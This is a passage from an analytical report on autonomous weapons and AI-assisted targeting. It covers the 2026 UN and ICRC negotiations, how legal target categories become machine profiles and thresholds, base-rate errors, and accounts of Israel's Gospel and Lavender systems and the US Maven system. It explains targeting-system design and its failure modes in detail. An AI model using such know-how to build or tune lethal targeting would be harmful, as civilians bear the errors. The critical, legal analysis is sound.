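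Delegations complained that the notion was vague, and the group had already struggled with the underlying question. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a civil society account of the talks, describes in den Bosch asking whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise judgement beforehand. Türkiye's delegate takes the looser view in a United Nations transcript, stating that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase. The ICRC holds that people cannot delegate the legal assessments to a machine.

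The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the report provides that states should operate these weapons under a responsible human chain of command and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. States should suitably limit the types of target, the duration, the geographic area and the scale of the operation, and should be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong.

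The list covers nearly everything a commander would have to set in advance, but it gives no values. One state could limit its drones to radars at sea for twenty minutes, another could let its drones search for and attack vehicles around a town for a day, and both would comply if each considered its own limits suitable. The list also gives no figure for how certain a match must be.

The December 2025 draft left out an earlier version's call for states to ensure that a weapon's effects were adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for this language to be restored, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records similar complaints from participants in the talks. The July 2026 draft again included requirements of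 this kind for the weapon's operation and functioning.

In presenting the final version, in den Bosch described the milder requirement that people be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting that September, also records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. An officer may understand that a strike will destroy a truck without knowing why the weapon selected it, so a requirement to understand effects does not necessarily cover the selection criteria.

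Human Rights Watch identified another gap in the draft, which obliged states to preserve human judgement and control but did not clearly prohibit weapons that inherently lack them. A state could then blame the absence of control on how its forces used a weapon instead of giving the weapon up.

### What the Geneva conference decided

At a review conference that closed overnight on 20–21 November 2026, the treaty's parties considered the group's report and endorsed the elements. According to 日本時事新聞, which draws on the final document, they gave the group the new task of producing, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how the laws of war apply to these weapons and how states should implement them. The parties left the instrument's legal nature open. The group will meet for ten days a year, and its 2028 report must recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol.

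The decision does not contain the word "negotiate". It is still a step beyond the 2023 mandate, under which the group could only formulate elements. The outcome fell between two proposals:

- The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029.
- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol, with a draft ready for the treaty meeting in 2027.

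The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a recommendation for a protocol. On 29 October, outside that forum, a committee of the UN General Assembly called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (New Indian Express, 2026) reported that most states at the conference favoured a binding agreement, but that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

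### The ICRC's proposals

The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a treaty. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and to restrict the rest. In its view, the group had mostly restated general principles of existing law. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC also complained that the final text left out the ban on unpredictable weapons even though it had wide support.

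That ban would address opacity more directly than anything the group agreed. Because it concerns a weapon's effects, it might still allow a neural network whose inner workings nobody can follow, if users could foresee and account for what it would attack. Good test results alone might not be enough, because they don't show which features the weapon relies on or when it will fail.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes a ban on targeting people that would cover any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any weapon whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

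The ban would cover even Davidovic's self-defending base, where a person has spelled out the target profile. Spelling it out removes the opacity, but the profile can still be incomplete. For example, a soldier who walks up to surrender, still in uniform and carrying a rocket launcher, may match every feature in it.

For objects, the ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. A tank is a military objective whatever its crew is doing, whereas a civilian bus is one only while it carries troops and may have lost that status by the time the weapon finds it. The rule would also exclude some lawful targets. If the warehouse in the NATO example were an ordinary commercial building, it would be a military objective only because of the rockets inside. An officer could order a strike on it, but an autonomous weapon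 would not be allowed to select it. The December 2025 draft contained this restriction, but the group had removed it by July.

| | US directive | British policy | UN elements, September 2026 | ICRC proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target types | Intended targets form part of the senior review | Depend on context | Suitable limits | Military objectives by nature, never people |
| Area and duration | Whatever the commander and operator intend | Depend on context | Suitable limits | Keep the limits in the UN elements |
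| Certainty | "Sufficient confidence", no figure | No figure | No figure | No figure, but a ban on unpredictable weapons |
| Software that only recommends | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### The case for flexible wording

The United States argued before the conference that states can revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when used properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia argued similarly at the preparatory meeting and said that states should decide for themselves which forms and methods of control to use. Japan argued in a 2024 submission to the UN that rules work only if the countries with advanced technology take part.

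This case is partly right. A gun that shoots down missiles over open water and a drone that looks for vehicles near a town need different supervision, and any single limit on duration would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. A treaty that the main producers of these weapons refuse to join would also leave much of the problem unsolved.

The opposing view, which in den Bosch described to Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint, is that the laws of war bind states and individuals, not machines, so there may be gaps in accountability. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law.

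A rule could stay flexible by letting each commander choose the duration, the area and the certainty threshold, while requiring the commander to record those choices and the reasons for them before launch. This rule would suit the gun and the drone equally well, and investigators could later compare the record with what the weapon did. Without such a record, a commander can decide after the attack what level of judgement was "appropriate".

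### Software that only recommends

Most of these texts cover only weapons. Directive 3000.09 expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The UN group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon excludes cases in which the people who plan or carry out the attack determine the specific target and the timing. If an officer takes a name from a list like Lavender's and orders a strike for midnight, the attack falls outside that description, even if the officer spent only a few seconds on the name and software did all the searching.

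British policy applies to such software because it covers AI across defence. The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which the directive reproduces, also cover AI across defence. They require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology. Neither government specifies how long an officer must spend on a recommendation, what evidence must come with it, or what score is high enough to act on.

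The firmest international rule on attacking someone whose name a targeting system recommended is still the duty in Additional Protocol I to do everything feasible to verify the target. That duty applies whatever tool produced the name. The drafters wrote "feasible" in 1977 with human staffs and paper files in mind, and armies now have to work out what the word requires when software proposes names faster than analysts can check them.

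## Identification: turning a lawful category into something a machine can match

The laws of war describe lawful targets in terms such as "combatant", "military objective" and "direct part in hostilities", which no sensor measures. Before a machine can search for targets, people have to turn these terms into measurements. They list observable signs of the legal category, choose proxy features that a computer can measure, combine these into a target profile and set a certainty threshold. Different people take these steps, often without knowing what the others assumed.

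### From legal category to threshold

Suppose an army wants software to search for rocket launchers and members of an armed group. States have defined the legal categories, and the commander decides, with legal advice, which ones the operation will target. A rocket launcher is a military objective by nature, but a person's status depends on conduct and can change within minutes. Soldiers may attack a civilian who is firing a mortar, but not a fighter who is surrendering. When the order reaches the engineers, they understand "launcher" roughly as the lawyer did, but their definition of "fighter" probably leaves out exceptions such as surrender.

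Analysts then list the observable signs. A launcher has tubes or rails on a heavy vehicle. A fighter may carry a weapon or take orders from a known commander, but members of many armed groups dress as civilians, and shopkeepers and police officers carry guns too. Some signs are too weak to justify an attack alone. Sari notes that under the US Department of Defense's law of war manual, being a male of military age is not a sufficient basis for an attack.

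Many signs of membership never reach a sensor, so data scientists look for proxies, which are measurable features that stand in for the legally relevant fact. They may choose these by hand or let a model find them in labelled examples. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, explain that designers turn to machine learning partly for tasks that people can do but can't put into words, such as riding a bicycle. Designers are therefore most likely to let a model find the features for the categories that are hardest to define, and the legal adviser may never learn what those features are. A proxy can also stop indicating the fact it stands in for. For example, frequent changes of address may suggest that a man is in hiding, but not after a bombing campaign has forced half the city to move.

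Engineers combine the features into a target profile. In a 2019 discussion paper, Article 36 distinguishes this profile from the set of things the user means to hit. The user of an anti-personnel mine, for example, means to hit enemy soldiers, but the mine's profile is typically anything that presses on it with more than 10 kilograms, including a child or a sheep. A typical anti-vehicle mine needs more than 150 kilograms, so fewer unintended things set it off, but a school bus still would.

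A narrow profile misses real targets whose sensor data do not quite fit. A crude one catches more of them, but also more of everything else, so it is acceptable only where little else is around. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. A commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles can use it in an empty desert, but on a road with civilian traffic it could cause heavy civilian losses. The commander can take this into account only if they know that civilian engines also match the profile. This is easy to find out for a mine or a heat sensor, but a neural network's profile consists of a very large number of numerical weights, and engineers learn what matches it mostly by trying examples.

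Someone must also set the certainty threshold, which is how strong a match has to be. The commander should make this decision, because it determines how many wrong attacks the army will accept in order to miss fewer targets. The threshold can look like a technical setting, however, and an engineer may fill in a default value.

### What people verify and what the weapon verifies

All of this describes a category, but the legal duty to verify a target applies to the particular object or person the attacker is about to hit. Sari points out that knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not help a crew tell whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. He divides the duty into four parts, which can fail separately. Staff may gather plenty of information that turns out to be unreliable. The Danish military manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent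 of each other, so two reports that both derive from one intercepted call count as one. Even with sound evidence and a correct legal characterisation, an attack can fail at individuation, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the evidence concerns. For example, a file on an enemy officer may be correct in every detail, but the strike may still kill a cousin who borrowed his car.

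Saying that machines "identify" targets obscures these differences. Sari counts at least five senses of the word in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, from detecting an object to classifying it in law. A manufacturer may use the word to mean detection while a diplomat understands it as legal classification.

Sari uses two Israeli weapons as models of how people and machines can divide the work. The first, the Harpy, is made by Israel Aerospace Industries to attack air defences. Before launch, its operators set an area for it to patrol and load a library of known hostile radar signals. The Harpy circles, compares any signal it detects with the library, and dives on a match. If the radar switches off before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

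People complete the legal characterisation before launch, when they decide that active hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, assemble the signal library and set the level of certainty. The weapon gathers some of the information, assesses how well a signal matches, and picks out one emitter as the target. Sari considers the weapon's share modest because sending out such signals is what defines a hostile air-defence radar.

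This is true of the word "radar" but less so of "hostile". If a neighbouring state has bought the same model, its radar may send out a very similar signal. The operators must exclude such radars through their choice of area and library, which they can do because they know exactly what the weapon matches.

The second model is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by Rafael that uses deep learning to recognise types of target through a camera. In its standard use, a pilot selects the type and assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a more independent version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows in advance. It classifies what it finds, chooses among the matches and tracks the chosen object until impact.

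People still complete the legal characterisation in advance, but the camera registers only shapes and textures that went with self-propelled guns in the training images. Individuation is then only as good as the link between those learned features and actual guns. The system might match a crane carrier with a long boom or miss a gun under camouflage netting. Unlike the Harpy's operators, operators who do not know which features the model uses cannot choose the area with those features in mind.

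Sari is also concerned that a weapon that learned by adjusting its own profiles or thresholds would no longer merely be applying a classification that people had made. Article 36 proposes a ban on systems that can change the conditions under which they apply force.

### How certain an attacker must be

Lawyers have argued for decades about how much doubt an attacker may have about whether a target is lawful. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I holds that even slight doubt obliges planners to call for more information. Sari reports that many reject this as unrealistic because wartime intelligence is rarely complete. In his summary, national positions require less certainty than the commentary does, and they differ from each other. The last column of the table applies each position to an invented analyst who considers it 60 percent likely that a target is lawful.

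| State | Standard | At 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" | Depends on whether a 40 percent doubt is substantial |
| Norway | More likely than not | Met |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty | Probably not met |
| United States | An honest and genuine good-faith belief, not "mere speculation" | Depends on the analyst's belief and the evidence behind it |

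Expert manuals do not specify a threshold of certainty, and Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed one. In his view, the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the risk that a mistaken identification would create. A ship's crew with seconds to stop what looks like an incoming missile may act on less certainty than a planner who wants to bomb a family home to kill one low-ranking fighter.

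None of these standards converts directly into a cut-off on a model's score. Norway's seems the easiest to convert, but a cut-off of 50 out of 100 would match it only if the score were a probability, and many scores are not. A score is calibrated if about 80 percent of the people who receive an 80 are members, and likewise for other scores. Without calibration, an 80 may mean only that a person resembles known members more than someone with a 79 does.

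Calibration also holds only in conditions like those in which engineers measured it. Kwik and Van Engers warn that a reliability estimate made beforehand may not hold in use, because real-world inputs can differ greatly from training data. War changes these inputs by changing how people travel, make phone calls and live.

Even a calibrated score reflects only the evidence the model received. An analyst may know that a man with a score of 85 is a doctor who treats fighters, which explains all his contacts. The legal standards concern what the attacker may conclude from all reasonably available information, including this fact. The American standard also concerns a person's honest belief, which a computer cannot supply. If Sari is right that the required certainty varies with the stakes, one cut-off for a whole list will be too strict for some targets and too lax for others.

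### Why a good classifier can flag mostly the wrong people

Armed groups usually make up a small part of the population, which makes errors far more common than a classifier's test results suggest. Take an invented region of 1,000,000 people, of whom 2 percent, or 20,000, belong to an armed group. A classifier correctly flags 90 percent of them, which is 18,000 people. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980,000, which is 49,000 people. The list therefore has 67,000 names, and only 27 percent of them are members:

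18,000 / (18,000 + 49,000) ≈ 0.27

Now suppose the engineers cut the rate of wrong flags to 0.5 percent. The classifier still finds 18,000 members but wrongly flags only 4,900 others, so 79 percent of the people on the list are members. An army applying Norway's standard could not rely on the first list alone for anyone on it. The second list would meet the standard for the average person on it, but not necessarily for everyone.

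The problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy. The first classifier is right about 95 percent of the people in the region because it doesn't flag most non-members. A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 98 percent.

The average also overstates how likely people near the cut-off are to be members. Suppose the army lowers the threshold of the better classifier, so that it finds 95 percent of members but wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. The list grows by 15,700 names. Only 1,000 of these are members, about one in sixteen, which is a much smaller share than among the people already on the list.

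An army can improve these odds by searching a smaller group. If earlier intelligence has narrowed the search to 50,000 people, including all 20,000 members, even the weaker classifier would flag 18,000 members and only 1,500 others, so 92 percent of the list would be correct. This assumes that the classifier still wrongly flags only 5 percent of non-members, which is optimistic because people who have come under suspicion probably resemble members more than their neighbours do. The earlier intelligence must also be independent of the classifier's data, or the army will be counting the same evidence twice.

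### When "member" has no fixed meaning

These calculations assume everyone agrees who the 20,000 members are. Suppose the group also governs the region and employs police officers, clerks and rescue workers. These employees share buildings, phone contacts and employers with the fighters, so the classifier tends to flag them too. Say 3,000 of the 4,900 people wrongly flagged by the better classifier are employees of this kind.

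The same model and list have different error rates depending on what "member" means. If it means a fighter, 4,900 of the 22,900 names are wrong, or 21 percent. If it means anyone who works for the group, 1,900 are wrong, or 8 percent. The difference is legally decisive because police officers and rescue workers are generally civilians.

The definition of "member" is applied at least twice, first when someone labels the training examples and again when someone decides which of the model's results count as correct. If both use the broad definition, the model learns to flag rescue workers and the test counts each one flagged as a success. A commander who reads "8 percent error" and takes "member" to mean "fighter" will think the list identifies fighters far more accurately than it does.

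### The Gospel and Lavender

Both difficulties appear in accounts of two systems that the Israel Defense Forces have used in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Wood and colleagues mention bridges, tunnels and power installations among the objects it evaluates. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in just over two months and that the army used AI to select many of them. The army credited the Gospel with finding enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, but critics called it unproven at best.

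The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, reviewed the 2021 fighting in Gaza and found that the Gospel's data included examples of targets but none of non-targets, because the army had discarded intelligence that analysts had examined and rejected. The institute's vice president later hoped that the army had fixed this. Without examples of non-targets, a model has little basis for learning how an ordinary building differs from a military one, and testers cannot measure how often it flags ordinary ones.

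Lavender recommends people as potential targets. The main account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its sister publication Local Call, based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. According to them, the system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

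The officers linked the system's wide use to a change of policy. In earlier wars, the army had allowed strikes on people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers built the case against each one by hand. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever their rank. It then had far more people to identify, and it knew much less about each because it had not routinely tracked junior members.

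About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that it had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases, and the army then approved its sweeping use. This test was better than one of overall accuracy because it measured the share of Lavender's selections that were correct, which avoided the base-rate trap. The sample was also large enough that chance alone would probably have shifted the result by only a few points.

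Even so, if the rate had held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them would have had no such affiliation. There are also reasons to think the rate did not hold for the people the army attacked.

The staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, a broader category than lawful targets. An officer who had worked with Lavender's data scientists told +972 Magazine that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and trained the system partly on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and on civil defence workers. He objected that this made Lavender more likely to flag other civilians with similar patterns of communication. Another source called the boundary vague and asked whether someone who had left Hamas, or who helped it without a salary, counted as an operative.

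Another reason is that the army changed the threshold. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that on days without enough high-rated targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that they were under constant pressure to find more. The number of people marked depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is", and with a broad definition the system brought up police officers and civil defence staff. A test at one threshold is weak evidence of how accurate a list will be at a lower one, because the added names are usually the least certain. On Sari's view of certainty, the army also lowered the threshold for the wrong reason, because a shortage of targets does not make killing a junior fighter more valuable or a mistake less harmful.

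These accounts also describe failures to pick out the right person. Officers located people through their phones, but Gazans often lent, lost or passed on their phones during the war. B. said it was common for a target to have given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, whom the army then bombed at home. In such cases the strike would kill the wrong person even if Lavender was right about the phone's original owner. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, just to confirm that the voice was male, a check that could not detect that another man had the phone.

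Some of the officers defended the approach. One said that war leaves no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army has to accept a margin of error. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right about the soldier, but a fair comparison would need the error rate of human analysts working from the same files and definition. A low average error rate also doesn't satisfy the duty to verify each target. If a few more minutes of listening would have shown that the phone had changed hands, and the army could have spared those minutes, it had a duty to keep listening, whatever the list's error rate.

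Sari recounts that in a 2006 case on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required "information which has been most thoroughly verified" about the identity and activity of a civilian said to be taking a direct part in hostilities. The court described the army's burden as heavy.

### The army's denial and what remains in dispute

The army rejected the officers' account. In a statement reported by The Washington Times (2024), it denied using an AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives". It told the Guardian, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It told +972 Magazine that its tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently verify that every target is lawful. Wood and colleagues report that Israel has likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet.

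Four days after the investigation appeared, UPI (2024) reported that an army spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, had defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets. The two sides therefore agree that the software exists and that officers use it when preparing attacks, but they disagree about whether it predicts who is a militant and whether anyone checks the result.

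The army's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a lecture that one of its officers gave in 2023. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine, the head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he says, and he says that people make the final decisions. The evidence against the army's account of checking is weaker. Its directives may well require an independent examination, as it says, but a written rule does not show what officers did in the first weeks of the war. The claim that they skipped the examination rests on the six officers' accounts. Fortune (2024) and other outlets repeated those accounts without confirming them independently, and +972 Magazine had shared its interviews with the Guardian.

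*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis published by the British defence think tank RUSI nearly nine months into the war, concluded that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Its author had earlier argued that the Gospel played only a limited part in targeting, and wrote that the reports on Lavender had challenged many assumptions. But the analysis cautioned that nobody could fully judge the reported claims, including those of +972 Magazine, unless the army opened its systems to inspection.

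Inspecting the model alone would leave much of this unresolved. The army would also have to release the definition of "operative" its staff used when checking the sample, the threshold in force each day, and records of what analysts examined before each strike.

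## Ranking: what makes one target better than another

Even if every target on an army's list is lawful and the evidence behind each one is sound, the army still has to decide what to attack first, because it has limited aircraft, missiles and time. Sari points out that selecting something ordinarily means preferring it to alternatives according to some criteria. For lawful targets, most of those criteria come from the commander.

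### How staff put lawful targets in order

NATO staff start from the commander's intent, a statement of what the operation should achieve. They break it down into tasks and tie each proposed target to one of them. Ekelhof explains that this lets them trace every target back to a goal. Ekelhof also quotes a US Air Force warning that when people absorbed in daily detail forget the goal, their work can turn into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

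Staff also sort targets by type. A high-value target is something the enemy commander needs to carry out the enemy's plan. A high-payoff target is a high-value target whose loss would also greatly help the attacker's plan. Suppose the enemy depends on a fuel depot in the north and a radar in the south, so both are high-value. If the attacking commander wants to send aircraft through the south, the radar is high-payoff and the depot is not. If the commander decides to advance in the north instead, the depot may become high-payoff and the radar may stop being so, even though neither target has changed.

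Urgency can move a target up the list, as with the launcher that was about to drive out of reach. Urgency is partly political, since guidance from NATO's political leaders can name possible time-sensitive targets in advance.

US Army staff record the result as a prioritised list of high-payoff targets, with a matrix that sets out when and how to attack each one and the intended effect. If an attack doesn't achieve that effect, they have to reconsider their own plan. The list is therefore tied to a plan that people can read and argue about.

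The ranking also depends on which weapons are available. A high-ranked bunker may move down the list if only one kind of bomb can break it and only six of those bombs are left. Disproportionate expected civilian harm legally rules out an attack, and among the remaining targets, expected harm is a reason to prefer one to another. NATO also considers whether an attack would fit the alliance's public messaging.

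### What Article 57(3) adds

The law's one rule for choosing among lawful targets is Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I. When several objectives offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians. Suppose an army could stop trains from reaching the front for a week by destroying either a bridge in open country or a junction beside a town. It would have to choose the bridge, where fewer civilians are at risk.

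The rule does not define "similar", so it is unclear what the army should do if hitting the junction would stop the trains for nine days. The rule also applies only when an army is choosing between targets. An army with good reason to destroy both the bridge and the junction is arguably not doing that, so the rule would not settle which to hit first. The ICRC regards the rule as customary law, but the United States, which has not ratified the protocol, has disputed this.

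Otherwise the law gives very little guidance on which target is best. It does not determine whether the radar should come before the depot, how much a day's delay matters, or how much extra advantage would justify a further risk to civilians when that risk is still not excessive. A commander who attacks lawful targets in a poor sequence may lose the campaign without breaking any targeting rule.

### Three targets and three orders

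Software that ranks targets has to settle these questions somehow, and a weighted sum is a simple way to do it. In an invented example, staff score three lawful targets from 0 to 10 for military advantage, urgency and expected civilian harm. All three have passed the proportionality test. The program multiplies each score by a weight, adds the first two results and subtracts the third:

score = (*w*₁ × advantage) + (*w*₂ × urgency) − (*w*₃ × harm)

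The last three columns of the table show the totals under different weights, given in the same order as in the formula.

| Target | Advantage | Urgency | Harm | Cautious weights (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | Aggressive weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | No weight on urgency (0.6, 0, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 1 | **4.5** | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 2 | 3.7 | 5.5 | **3.4** |
| C | 9 | 6 | 6 | 3.9 | **6.9** | 3.0 |

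Under the cautious weights, A ranks first with 4.5. Under the aggressive weights, C ranks first with 6.9, although it scores 6 for civilian harm and A scores 1. If urgency has no weight, B ranks first. Changing the weights can therefore put any of the three first, even when the facts about them stay the same.

A small adjustment can also cause the switch. If the weight on urgency stays at 0.2 and the three weights add up to 1, C overtakes A once the weight on advantage passes 0.575. An engineer tuning the software could make that change without realising that it altered how much civilian lives count.

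Suppose a reviewer sees only the list "C, A, B". The reviewer can check that each target is lawful and in the right place, but cannot tell which value judgement put C first. C could rank first because the commander badly needs it destroyed, or because somebody decided that harm to civilians should count for a tenth of the total.

A weighted sum can also conflict with Article 57(3). A and B score 6 and 7 for advantage, which most people would call similar, and A endangers civilians less. If the army needs to attack only one of them, the rule favors A, but B ranks higher under the last set of weights because its slightly larger advantage outweighs the additional harm. A programmer could prevent this by applying the rule as a separate check, which would flag any pair of alternatives with similar advantage in which the more harmful one ranks higher.

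The scores need as much scrutiny as the weights. A 6 for civilian harm might stand for six expected deaths, or sixty, or a hospital without power. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, argues that relying too heavily on computational models may displace the qualitative judgement that a lawful proportionality decision needs, and may make civilian harm seem normal. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, similarly contends that AI "mechanises" the relatively indeterminate parts of targeting law. An officer who ranks targets by feel also weighs harm against advantage, perhaps less consistently than a scoring system. But the officer can be asked how the hospital affected the ranking, which can't be worked out from a total of 6.9.

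### How a ranking can serve the wrong aim

Even when a program's weights are clear, its rankings can easily work against the commander's aims if it optimises something simple to count. Suppose a headquarters judges its targeting staff by the number of targets struck per day. A command bunker takes six sorties to destroy and a roadside checkpoint takes one. A program tuned to raise the daily total will recommend six checkpoints before the bunker, and the staff's figures will improve while the enemy's headquarters keeps operating. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that room for deliberation shrinks once people associate success with the speed and scale of targeting. Staff under that pressure are also less likely to notice that the bunker has not been destroyed.

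Engineers may instead let a model learn the weights from past human decisions, but many different weights can fit the same choices. Suppose a commander once attacked C before A. The aggressive weights fit this choice, but so do weights of 0.7, 0 and 0.3, which describe a commander who cares three times as much about civilian harm and does not care about urgency. Now suppose two new targets each score 5 for urgency. One scores 8 for advantage and 7 for harm, and the other scores 6 and 2. The aggressive weights rank the more harmful target higher, by 5.9 to 5.0, while the other weights rank the less harmful one higher, by 3.6 to 3.5.

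More decisions would narrow the range of possible weights only if commanders kept making them for the same reasons. If commanders passed over bridges all spring because heavy bombs were scarce, a model trained on their choices may learn to rank bridges low and keep doing so after the bombs arrive.

A commander's aims may also conflict. The air staff may want ten radars destroyed to open a route, while the artillery staff want ten enemy batteries destroyed to protect a town, and there may be weapons for only ten strikes. In a meeting, the two staffs would argue until someone decided. A program that gives both aims equal weight may recommend striking five of each, which could leave enough radars to close the route and enough batteries to shell the town.

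Some of the most important errors come from targets missing from the list. Suppose cloud hides target A from the satellites. Under the cautious weights, C now leads B by 3.9 to 3.7. The arithmetic is correct, but the commander chose those weights to spare civilians, and the list now starts with the target whose attack would endanger them most. A cut-off has the same effect if the screen shows only the top 50 candidates and the less harmful alternative is number 51. Article 57(3) gives little protection because officers cannot choose an alternative they don't know about.

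### What is public about the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, has the fullest public record of any fielded system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

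Maven combines many streams of intelligence on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can pick a target, compare the aircraft and other assets able to strike it, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. That is convenient, but it may leave officers with fewer independent lists to compare.

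In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, Maven compares weapons rather than targets. The user has already chosen what to attack, and the system compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. These criteria are easy to check because they are measured in standard units.

Accounts of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, describe software that ranks targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders can have Maven list targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* cites a Washington Post report, based on three people familiar with the system, that it helped with "target prioritization". The Decoder's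 *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, also drawing on the Post, adds that Maven suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance.

These accounts overlap in their sources and do not explain what makes a target important or who does the ranking. An earlier part of Maven, the Target Workbench, let operators put targets in order. "Ranking" could therefore mean anything from sorting a table by a column an officer chose to applying a model's estimate of military value. The Decoder also cites a Guardian report that the system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. If so, one program assesses both which targets are permissible and which are preferred, and it is not publicly known whether it keeps the two assessments separate.

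The best-known figure about Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors. In a series of exercises, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats the comparison and adds that units with Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100.

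This saves a great deal of labour, even allowing for the difference between exercises against practice targets and a war. But it measures how efficiently a cell processes targets, and an efficient cell can still attack them in the wrong order. Probasco reports that the general who championed the project judged its progress by how efficient targeting became, and that army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, each one to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 worked at that pace, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, which is little time to check whether one target should rank above another.

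Officials have described the Iran campaign in similar terms. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, cited that total in September 2026 and commented, "That's data-centric warfare." Another official said at the same event that the number of Maven users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000.

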